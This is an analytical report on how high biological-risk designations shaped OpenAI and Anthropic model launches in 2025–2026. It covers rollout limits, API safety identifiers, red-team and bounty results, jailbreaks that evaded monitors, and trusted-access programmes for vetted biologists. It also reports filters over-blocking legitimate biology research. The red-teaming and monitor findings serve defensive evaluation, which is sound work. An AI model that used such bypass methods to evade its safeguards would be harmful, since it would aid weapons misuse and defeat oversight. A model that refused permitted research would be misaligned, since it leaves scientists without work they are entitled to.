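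OpenAI had been more restrictive with Operator. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reported that only Pro subscribers could use it when it reached Europe in March 2025. Operator, which had no High designation, stayed on the most expensive plan for months, while ChatGPT agent reached cheaper plans within a week despite having one. The agent's successor, ChatGPT Work, came out in July 2026 alongside GPT-5.6, which OpenAI also treated as High. OpenAI again staged access by plan on the web and on phones, but The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work, a new agent* reports that the desktop app was open to every plan at once, including the free one.

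The message limits are harder to explain because OpenAI gave no reason for them. Pro subscribers could send the agent 400 messages a month and other subscribers 40. OpenAI expected someone building a weapon to need the agent's help over weeks or months, so a limit of 40 messages a month would slow that person down. But OpenAI did not list the limits among its biological safeguards, and it sold extra messages to customers who ran out, which would be strange for a safety measure but is normal for a product that uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's later help page, *ChatGPT agent*, says a related limit, on how many tasks a user can run at once, is meant to keep the product working well for everyone.

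When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said only that it was "still working on enabling access" in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI had often delayed products in Europe even when they had no biological designation. Operator reached these countries about three weeks after Australia, Britain and Japan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list many smaller features that it first withheld from much of Europe, including memory, video in voice chats and connections to Dropbox. Deep research is a partial exception, since OpenAI (2025) opened it to European Pro subscribers on 5 February, before Plus subscribers anywhere had it. OpenAI later released GPT-5 worldwide on launch day, although its reasoning model was also designated High, which suggests that the designation did not cause the agent's delay in Europe.

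European rules on privacy or digital services are a more likely cause, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) attributes the wait to "compliance and infrastructure updates" without naming a source. The length of the wait is also unclear. BGR's reviewer, a Plus subscriber in Europe, was using the agent about a week after launch, when The Bridge Chronicle still described the region as waiting. OpenAI later made the agent available in every country it serves.

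### How press reports blurred the causes

Journalists understandably paid more attention to the risk of a bioweapon than to the agent's disabled memory. Nolan (2025) opened her Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, by saying that the agent might help someone build a biological weapon. She described the designation as precautionary but did not mention prompt injection. Readers who then found the agent's memory turned off would know of no serious danger other than the biological risk that could explain it.

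VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* connects biosafety to the memory, terminal and Watch Mode limits more directly. It describes a red team of 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and presents the limits as responses to weaknesses found in testing. But those researchers tested the biological safeguards. Several cybersecurity organisations separately tested for prompt injection, and OpenAI kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. VentureBeat also credits the 16 researchers with 40 hours of testing that another organisation, FAR.AI, carried out.

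The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* wrongly gives the agent's new abilities, such as acting on the web, as the reason for the biological designation. OpenAI had based the designation on gradual improvement in biology over several models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* reports that tests "confirmed" the agent could give step-by-step help that might make biological threats easier to create, which makes the evidence sound firmer than OpenAI had claimed.

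These reports make the designation seem more disruptive than it was. Regular ChatGPT users would quickly notice the missing memory, but most would never ask a question that triggered the biology filters.

### Testing the biological safeguards

The safeguards could still have delayed the launch, because OpenAI would not release the agent without them. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that doing so would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI therefore had to test the safeguards before launch and fix any that didn't work.

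The 16 biosafety testers used a pre-release version of the product with early versions of the monitors. All had done biological red-teaming for OpenAI before. Each chose a scoring guide based on a route to a weapon that OpenAI considered plausible, and tried to get the agent to provide as much of the content it listed as possible. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe, and another 69 they considered safe but worth a second look. In 25 of those 69, the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology.

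Of the 179 submissions, 16 (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it did not publish how many fell into each group. The 9% figure is not a success rate for attackers, because the testers chose what to submit and OpenAI did not report how many attempts they made.

OpenAI made the fixes through "moderation or product changes". It did not describe the product changes, which could have ranged from a small adjustment to the loss of a useful function. Its mention of them is the best evidence that concern about biological risk may have altered the agent beyond its answers and filters, but a major change would probably have appeared in OpenAI's list of the agent's limits.

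FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each bypassing some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so a failure there could undermine the whole defence. But it considered this approach better than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal how the model interprets the user's intent. Overall, FAR.AI found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

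The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more serious problems. OpenAI gave it information that ordinary attackers would not have, including the monitors' private reasoning and the text of the policies they enforced. The institute began by testing o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but OpenAI did not publish separate results for it.

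The institute found seven universal attacks, which is a lot for a system meant mainly to prevent them. Its privileged access made the attacks easier to find, and the testing was intended to find them before launch. Still, OpenAI did not report a final round in which the institute tried and failed to find another. OpenAI planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing, so it evidently did not delay the launch until the institute had checked the repaired version.

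Starting on o3 also let OpenAI do some of this work before the agent was ready. OpenAI did not say when the four rounds happened, so they could have run alongside other preparations or delayed the launch by a few weeks. FAR.AI's two weeks would have been fairly easy to fit into a normal launch schedule.

OpenAI also used the red-teaming to test its system for banning users. It sent two days of the testers' traffic through its automated and human review. The system flagged every tester active on those days, and staff banned all their accounts. This was an easy test, because the testers spent their working hours on dangerous requests. The result gives little idea of how quickly OpenAI would notice someone who asked one dangerous question a week among hundreds of ordinary ones, or how often it would ban a legitimate biologist.

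### How far outsiders could rely on the safeguards

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran reviewed the launch favourably for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. She recommended several of OpenAI's practices to other developers, including outside testing, a detailed system card and continued monitoring after release. OpenAI had found that making a weapon would take far more than one conversation, and she called this finding a critical part of its safety system. But she left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for looser access, and how fast it would catch a malicious user. She thought the answers would determine whether the safeguards succeeded.

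Those questions mattered more for the agent than for OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI could argue that o3 was too weak in biology to need High safeguards. It gave up that argument with the agent, so its case for release depended on the safeguards working. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that such safeguards had become "an operational requirement". The designation changed the case for release a great deal, even though most users saw little difference.

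OpenAI's case was strongest on filtering, where it had published error rates and brought in outside testers. It was weaker on gradual misuse. OpenAI considered it unlikely that a user could collect dangerous information piece by piece, citing its study in which novices gained little from the agent. But each quiz in that study lasted an hour, whereas OpenAI's own account of the threat involved weeks or months of use.

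Bans are also a weak barrier if a banned user can open another account. OpenAI said it had measures against this, but did not describe them or report testing them. A ban might still slow an attacker down and cost them money, and the possibility of being reported to the police might deter some people.

OpenAI published even less about the security of the model's weights. The system card briefly covers general measures such as access controls, monitoring and teams that look for insider threats, but OpenAI did not say there whether these met its framework's security requirements for a High model.

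## GPT-5: free users, the API and an unpatched jailbreak

OpenAI released GPT-5 far more widely than ChatGPT agent, its first product designated High. People with free ChatGPT accounts could use gpt-5-thinking, the designated reasoning model, and developers could build it into their own products. OpenAI launched the model before it had finished fixing a jailbreak, found by the UK AI Security Institute, that got past every layer of the biological safeguards.

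### Which users got the reasoning model

BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) lists the limits OpenAI set for each plan at launch. Standard messages were those for which the router picked the model. Users could also select the reasoning model by hand, under a separate limit.

| Plan | Access from | Standard messages | Reasoning model, selected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
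| Free | 7 August | 10 every five hours | 1 a day |
| Plus | 7 August | 80 every three hours | 200 a week |
| Pro and Team | 7 August | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Enterprise and Education | The following week | Unlimited for Enterprise | None given |

The free plan therefore included the designated model from the first day, but many free users had to wait. OpenAI warned that the rollout to free accounts might take a few days, and Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* reported that free users would get the full reasoning ability gradually. On 8 August, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the rollout was taking longer than expected. The router had also broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", presumably because fewer questions reached the reasoning model.

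A limit of one message a day would slow down someone trying to build a weapon. But the router could also switch to the reasoning model automatically, and BGR reports that these switches did not count towards the weekly limits. If OpenAI treated the daily limit on free accounts the same way, a persistent free user could have reached the reasoning model many times a day.

The limits look like a way to ration computing power. OpenAI also capped standard messages, most of which went to a fast model it had not designated high-risk, and raised the caps for customers who paid more. The day after launch, Altman promised to double the limits for Plus subscribers. Enterprise and Education customers got access last, whereas a rollout designed to limit biological risk would more likely have started with them, because OpenAI could probably identify them most easily.

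GPT-5 also had higher message limits than ChatGPT agent. A Plus subscriber could send the reasoning model 200 messages a week, compared with 40 a month for the agent, although a single message to the agent could start a much longer task.

Altman said the main goal of GPT-5 was usefulness and "mass accessibility/affordability". ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Launch of GPT-5 Model Across All Tiers* (2025). OpenAI went further a year later, announcing in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.6 Luna, another High-designated model, would become the default for free users, with unlimited text chats and a button for deeper reasoning. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) dates the unlimited chats to the week of 10 August 2026.

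### The conditions for developers

GPT-5 was also the first High-designated model that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies' programs use a model. Developers could use the reasoning model directly, in three sizes, without ChatGPT's router. On launch day, Altman said GPT-5's API traffic was more than two billion tokens a minute.

OpenAI has more trouble policing an API than a chat service. In ChatGPT, it knows which account asked a question. An API request comes from a developer, who may be passing on a question from any of thousands of customers, so OpenAI can't easily tell which of them is responsible for a dangerous one. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI set out how it would deal with this:

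1. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer add a field called safety_identifier to each request. It may withdraw access if the developer declines.
2. The developer fills the field with a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises making the code by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that doesn't show the original. OpenAI can then connect one person's requests without learning the person's name.
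3. If OpenAI flags an end user, it may hold back each answer until its monitor has checked it. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt a harmful answer.
4. OpenAI may ban the end user by rejecting all future requests with that code.
5. If the developer seems to be evading the safeguards, OpenAI may review the account, delay its answers or suspend it.
6. OpenAI may ask developers for payment or identity information, and may restrict or refuse access to those who haven't provided it.

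OpenAI has agreements with some customers not to keep the model's answers. It still screens those answers for dangerous biology and can act on what it finds. However, without stored answers, reviewers would presumably find it harder to notice someone who spread harmless-looking questions over several weeks.

Most of these conditions use the word "may", but OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, is more definite. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. The guide describes the identifiers as "recommended but not required", so a developer can ignore them until there is a problem.

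Suppose a homework app has 50,000 students, and one of them keeps asking how to make a virus more dangerous. If the app doesn't send OpenAI an identifier for each student, OpenAI can't tell which one is making the requests, and all 50,000 could lose GPT-5 after a week. With identifiers, OpenAI can delay that student's answers while it runs extra checks, then block the student if the violation is clear. The block is permanent because OpenAI cannot unblock an individual identifier.

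The scheme depends heavily on the developer. A blocked student who opens a new account with the app may get a new identifier, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. A malicious developer could invent a new identifier for every request. The threat of losing access gives honest developers a good reason to cooperate, but it matters less to someone who signed up to misuse the model. Identity checks would be more useful against such a person, but OpenAI does not mention them in the guide. Neither the guide nor the system card gives the number of developers OpenAI has checked, warned or cut off.

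OpenAI kept these rules for later models. The June 2026 edition of its *Safety checks* has the same steps, as does a later edition with code examples for GPT-6.1. By that later edition, OpenAI had extended the identifiers to image generation. OpenAI also uses them to respond to suspected hacking. If it sees suspicious cybersecurity requests from an organisation that has identifiers, it may temporarily cut off only the user concerned. Without identifiers, it may cut off the entire organisation. OpenAI tells people to contact support if it repeatedly blocks their harmless requests.

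According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, the safety identifier field replaced an older field, "user", that had the same purpose. Because OpenAI was adapting a field developers already had, the work probably took little of the time before launch. Most developers could use GPT-5 on the first day without sending identifiers or changing their products. Of the API conditions, the identity requirement comes closest to reshaping the launch, because it could have kept some developers out.

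### What the testers found

OpenAI first tested the model's safety training without the monitors. It reused two sets of prompts from the ChatGPT agent launch. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | Difficult prompts from biosafety testers | Risky prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 12% | 3.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.9% | 4.3% |
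| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 6.4% | 3.2% |

GPT-5's reasoning models were clearly safer than o3, but a patient attacker could still expect to get some unsafe answers, so safety depended heavily on the monitors.

People with biology doctorates, or studying for them, then compared the two larger models, gpt-5-thinking and o3, by trying to draw out harmful content and judging which model behaved more safely. They chose gpt-5-thinking 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 53% to 67%. In a separate exercise, testers tried to get each model to supply as much of the content on ten weapons-related checklists as possible. The results were similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more. GPT-5 had improved on o3, but probably not enough to make much difference to a skilled tester.

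In the largest test of the API by biologists, 19 people with doctorates in the field spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks, sharing their discoveries in a Slack channel. About half had attacked OpenAI's models through the API before, and OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology. They filed 46 reports of possible jailbreaks. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only three to be specific and practical enough to help someone develop a weapon. OpenAI said the monitor checking the model's answers would have blocked all three.

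That is one useful answer for every 127 hours of expert work, and a novice would probably need much longer. But three cases are too few to show much about the monitor's reliability. A monitor that catches 84% of dangerous replies, as this one did in OpenAI's own difficult test, would catch all three about 59% of the time. OpenAI did not report how many of the other 43 cases the monitor would have blocked.

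Gray Swan, a security company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, provided a much larger sample. Its participants made 28,367 attempts to get content from the ten checklists and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. The system blocked participants once every four messages on average. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types of attack and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two had been misgraded and did not need blocking.

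If those 58 were independent cases, the monitor's true miss rate would probably be below about 5%. But ten examples of one technique are likely to succeed or fail together. If each type of attack counts as a single case, there are only six, and a miss rate as high as 39% would still be possible at the same level of confidence. The results are good evidence that the monitor stopped the attacks people had found, but weaker evidence that it would stop a new type.

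FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API in one week, twice the hours it had spent on ChatGPT agent. It found several partial weaknesses, including one general technique that defeated some safeguard layers. That technique would have produced some information, though OpenAI expected its use to trigger action against the account. FAR.AI also found a possible attack on the whole system that evaded the monitors but made the model's answers much worse. It did not find a way to get high-quality answers past every layer.

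The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitors as it did for ChatGPT agent, found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's own refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the content that most of these produced, but one jailbreak evaded all the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the launch-day system card that this jailbreak "is being patched". OpenAI added a section on another subject to the card in April 2026 but did not update that sentence, so the card does not show when the repair was complete.

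It is also unclear how serious this jailbreak was. OpenAI had called the institute's seven attacks on the agent universal, but it did not use that term for this one. If the jailbreak worked on only a few questions, it would have been much less useful to a weapons maker.

### Why OpenAI launched anyway

OpenAI argued that anyone creating this jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. That is plausible for the person who develops an attack, because they have to try many versions that fail. It is much less reassuring about someone who receives the finished version, because an attack that evades every layer may not set off any flags the first time they use it.

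In the short term, however, few people could have been that second person. The institute had developed the attack with inside information and had no reason to publish it. OpenAI hosted GPT-5, so it could patch the model at any time. If a patch took days and a weapon took months, an attacker who discovered the same method on launch day would probably have found that it stopped working before they finished the weapon.

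OpenAI also accepted that people might discover universal jailbreaks it didn't know about. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks were hard to find, it could ban or report people who looked for them, and it expected to learn of public ones and fix them quickly. The tests support fairly well the claim that ordinary attackers would struggle to find one. Bans are less effective in the API, where banning an end user works only if the developer supplies honest identifiers. Quick fixes help only against jailbreaks that someone publishes or reports, and a person planning to make a weapon would have strong reason to keep theirs secret.

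OpenAI also listed the risk that its rules might not match expert opinion on which research was dangerous, though it thought they were more likely to block too much than too little. Another remaining risk was that it could be hard to tell a malicious developer from a developer with a malicious customer. OpenAI cited its red-teaming as evidence that its API controls worked, but the figures it published cover jailbreaks and the monitor, and don't show how often it correctly worked out who was behind a request.

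By launching GPT-5, OpenAI showed that it did not require every known jailbreak to be closed first. It treated FAR.AI's findings similarly, promising to strengthen the system after release. OpenAI took the same approach outside biology. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection and made 47 reports, ten of them notable. OpenAI fixed some of the problems before launch and left others for later.

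OpenAI launched GPT-5 despite a complete bypass, which makes it less likely that bad test results delayed the model for long. If that result did not stop the launch, few others in the card could have. OpenAI might still have delayed the launch over a worse result, such as a simple universal jailbreak that ordinary users were already sharing. It may also have fixed more serious problems in July and left only this one. The card does not give the date the institute found the jailbreak, so OpenAI could have learned of it too late to fix it before 7 August.

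A rule against launching with any unpatched jailbreak would also have been hard to follow. The institute had broken the safeguards of both High-designated products and would probably have found another jailbreak after the next repair. A more practical rule would have been to delay the launch until the institute had retried its known attack on the repaired system and failed. For a single jailbreak, that might have taken only a few days.

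OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported better results on biology. Expert testers again got past the model's own training, but the final safeguards blocked every serious biological jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those tests. The institute had been the most successful tester of the biological safeguards in 2025, but its published work on GPT-5.5's safeguards was about hacking, so it may not have tested the biological ones again.

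OpenAI repeated its GPT-5 decision when it launched a later model without the institute's confirmation that its revised hacking safeguards worked. The institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error in the version it sent back prevented the institute from checking the changes.

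In July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running 80 processors for a year, and planned to keep searching after launch. It had first released the model to a small group of partners, which gave outsiders time to test the safeguards before the public got access. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards during or after this limited release. But OpenAI said it had limited the release because the US government asked it to, and did not say that a test result had prompted the decision.

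OpenAI did interrupt its work for safety reasons the following month. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, while it made its research systems more secure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and that it also had to strengthen the model's protections against hacking before release. That model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5's High designation in biology.

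## Exemptions for vetted biologists

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask a chatbot the same question. Anthropic has pointed out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A filter based only on the text of a conversation can't establish why the user is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore planned a tier above ordinary access, often called trusted access, that would give organisations that passed certain checks answers the filters blocked for everyone else. Anthropic had rules for this tier when it launched Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI announced its own version the following month and still described it as unfinished a year later.

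### The 2025 programmes

Anthropic's policy required it to set terms for trusted users as part of ASL-3. In its launch report, it described a system for vetting organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's usage policy in the past. Those that passed could get exemptions from "certain classifier actions". A vaccine developer, for example, might be able to discuss growing a particular virus without the filter cutting off the answer. Anthropic kept monitoring exempt customers and could switch the filters back on if it suspected misuse or saw work outside the agreed scope. It applied the same access rules on its partners' cloud platforms.

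These terms suited established customers. A new biotechnology company with no record of using Claude would have had little evidence to offer, and a biologist working alone had no organisation for Anthropic to check. Anthropic didn't say how many exemptions it had granted by launch day, and it may not have granted any.

OpenAI announced its programme on 18 June 2025, in the post that prepared the public for models with High capability in biology. It was still building the programme when it published the system cards for ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the programme is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with OpenAI, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use of the models.

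Institutions admitted to OpenAI's programme receive more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. The programme therefore gives access to some of the middle level of OpenAI's classification but none of the top level. A vetted vaccine laboratory could get help with a protocol, for example, but not with evading DNA-order screening.

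Offering exemptions was probably harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from Claude, so it can turn off some of their actions for one customer. OpenAI also used monitors, but it had trained its models to keep their dual-use answers general, so switching off the monitors alone would often have left a vetted virologist with the same vague answer. This may be partly why the programme took so long, though OpenAI gave no explanation.

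It is unclear whether or when the programme opened. In mid-2026 the help page still began "We are building a trusted access program", but it also included instructions for applying and described what happens when OpenAI grants access. OpenAI may have quietly admitted a few institutions while it worked on something larger.

### Models sold only to vetted users

OpenAI's first programme with a definite opening date began on 16 April 2026, when the company launched GPT‑Rosalind, a reasoning model built for biology, drug discovery and medical research (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI offered it as a preview to selected business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), it reserved access for organisations that worked on improving human health, did legitimate research and had strong security and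 governance.

OpenAI made this model for biology, the subject it restricted most in its other models. Axios noted that researchers had warned about the misuse of AI trained on biological data, and that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the most sensitive data. Vetting customers does not stop someone from stealing the model, so the risk of misuse remains even if OpenAI chooses its customers well.

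OpenAI widened access in steps. On 29 May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reported that US federal agencies would also get the model early. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argued that frontier AI should give an advantage to people defending against biological threats. This is one of the better arguments for exemptions, because a filter that treats attackers and defenders alike can't give defenders an advantage.

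On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. It also offers a separate tier for vetted organisations that want to use its main models for biology. Applicants must describe their organisation and proposed work, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. This tier is closer than GPT-Rosalind to what OpenAI promised in June 2025, because it covers the general-purpose models whose answers OpenAI restricted. OpenAI's page about the tier is undated, so it is unclear how long biologists waited for it.

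Anthropic also used a restricted model as a step from exemptions for individual customers to a formal programme. HLTH (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to participants in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership, and to selected biology researchers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standardised way to admit vetted users but had no clear timeline.

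The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biological safeguards. Anthropic developed it with the US government and at first invited only selected US organisations, R&D World reported when Fable 5.1 was the current public model. By the release of Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

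Export controls also affected access more directly, forcing Anthropic to make Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. Anthropic then restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A European laboratory without Mythos 5 that summer might have been waiting for Anthropic, the US government or both.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' prompts and answers for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A drug company may not want anyone else to hold its unpublished research even that long. Anthropic has been developing a system to monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements barred Anthropic from keeping their data could use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms, but Anthropic mentioned no such arrangement for biologists.

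Some continued monitoring seems necessary, because a scientific career does not prove good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A check that asked only whether applicants were real scientists might have let them in. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A laboratory working for one of these states could have a respectable name, good security and a clean record as a customer, which is what Anthropic checked in 2025. Reviewing the proposed work, as OpenAI does, also helps, though applicants can lie about that too.

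### What working biologists could not get

Both companies acknowledged that their filters could get in the way of legitimate research. OpenAI wrote that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic told developers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that the filters might occasionally block legitimate requests and that it was still refining them. Neither statement includes a figure for how often biologists were affected.

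SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 answered nearly all safe biology prompts, which suggests that by mid-2026 OpenAI's filters rarely blocked a student's ordinary questions about cells. The result is less informative about virologists' access, because much of their normal work falls in the dual-use category, which OpenAI restricts on purpose.

The best-documented refusals came with Fable 5. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that Anthropic would pass questions about biology, chemistry and some other subjects to an older Opus model. Their complaint was understandable because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery. The filter still sent dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, to Opus 5 after Anthropic retrained it in August.

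Molecular design covers much of ordinary drug development. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results on protein design and analytical chemistry, which the company called representative of early drug development. The work used a combination of Mythos and Opus models. Most outside scientists could not have repeated it with the same models, because Anthropic was blocking life-science research in its most capable one. Anthropic said that an access programme for scientists was among its highest priorities.

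On 27 August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, with plans to add more. But biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). They could not use Fable 5 for research, although physicists with the same subscriptions could.

How much the virologist missed depends on the task. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic's published scores show roughly how much the filters reduce performance. On a general test of scientific research by an AI agent, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point difference is an average over many kinds of science, and a biologist whose every request touches a restricted subject would lose far more.

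Protein design gives a better idea of how useful an exemption is. Models had 24 hours to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed scored 82.6%, and the earlier Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. At least on this task, a vetted laboratory could therefore get most of the benefit from an unrestricted Opus 5.5. Access to the newest model may matter less to such a laboratory than permission to use an ordinary one without the filters, which is much closer to the exemption Anthropic described for Opus 4 in 2025.

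### Did the exemptions reshape the launches?

The companies probably would not have built special programmes for biologists if the filters had blocked only requests that no honest person makes. The programmes are therefore evidence that the designations took something useful away from ordinary users. For users who qualified for an exemption, the loss lasted until the exemption became available.

| Restriction | Began | First dated alternative for vetted users | Wait |
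|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Exemption rules, 22 May 2025 | None on paper |
| Limits on ChatGPT agent's biology answers | 17 July 2025 | GPT-Rosalind preview, 16 April 2026 | 273 days |
| Broad filters on Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Verification programme, after 27 August 2026 | More than 79 days for most |

The second wait was shorter than the table shows for any institutions that OpenAI quietly admitted to its special access programme. It may have been longer for laboratories that wanted ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 with looser limits, because GPT-Rosalind was a different product. The third wait does not count the few biologists who had Mythos 5 from the start.

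OpenAI therefore seems to have restricted biology for most of a year before it had a well-documented exemption. Delaying ChatGPT agent until the programme was ready would have withheld the whole product from everyone to spare a small group some inconvenience. A more reasonable criticism of the launch is that OpenAI could have exempted a handful of well-known laboratories by hand, as Anthropic's rules allowed, which would have been modest work compared with building the monitors.

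The high-risk designations are better described as adding safeguards to the 2025 launches than as reshaping them. A virologist could still use ChatGPT agent to search the literature, analyse data and write code, and lost mainly detailed help with a certain kind of laboratory work. This is even more true of Opus 4, because its filters covered only biological weapons and Anthropic had a way to lift them. But the product was different for the small number of people whose job was that laboratory work, and a promised exemption didn't help them until they received it.

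With Fable 5, Anthropic sent biologists' questions to an Opus model they could already use. Biologists kept the access they had but missed most of an upgrade that other customers got, and for months most of them had no way to request it. This reshaped the launch in a stronger sense, because Anthropic largely withheld the model from one profession and cited biological risk as the reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further with GPT-Rosalind and Mythos, limiting who could use them at all. Biology was only part of the reason for restricting Mythos. Anthropic had earlier called it too risky to release because it could outperform people at some hacking tasks, pharmaphorum reported. The danger from GPT-Rosalind was biological, but a specialised research model might have gone mainly to drug companies and large laboratories anyway. If OpenAI turned away a small biotechnology firm for weak security,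 that would be a clearer example of a customer losing access because of the risk.

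## Rewards for finding universal jailbreaks

Giving vetted biologists looser access makes sense only if the filters still stop everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered money to outsiders who could get past their filters. Anthropic ran three of these bounties before it launched Opus 4, early enough to act on the results. OpenAI's testers started only after its products were public, so their findings could lead to repairs but not stop a launch.

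### How a bounty works

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws instead of selling or publishing them. A jailbreak bounty pays for reports of ways around an AI model's safeguards. Participants usually apply or are invited. For its first biological bounty, OpenAI wanted people with experience in security, chemical and biological risk, or attacking AI systems (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Applicants sent a 150-word plan, and those OpenAI accepted had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

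The company gives every entrant the same list of forbidden questions. To win the top prize, an entrant must find a single method that gets the model to answer all of them. Graders check that the answers are detailed enough to be dangerous. The entrant reports the method confidentially. The company then confirms that it works, pays the reward and changes the safeguards to block the method.

Both companies set this demanding goal because they expected a weapons maker to need many answers. When Anthropic published its first results, Willison was disappointed by the choice, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. An attacker could also combine several partial jailbreaks. OpenAI partly addressed this by offering $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with more than one prompt, and $25,000 for doing so with a single prompt.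 The attacker would get the same answers either way, but the company would have more chances to block one of several methods.

### Anthropic's bounties before and after Opus 4

Anthropic first offered rewards for universal jailbreaks in summer 2024, with up to $15,000 for invited testers who could break safeguards it had not yet released. It worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited, 183 attacked the prototype classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak.

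From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an improved version, again on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on it over more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom had got past the first question. It offered no prize at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

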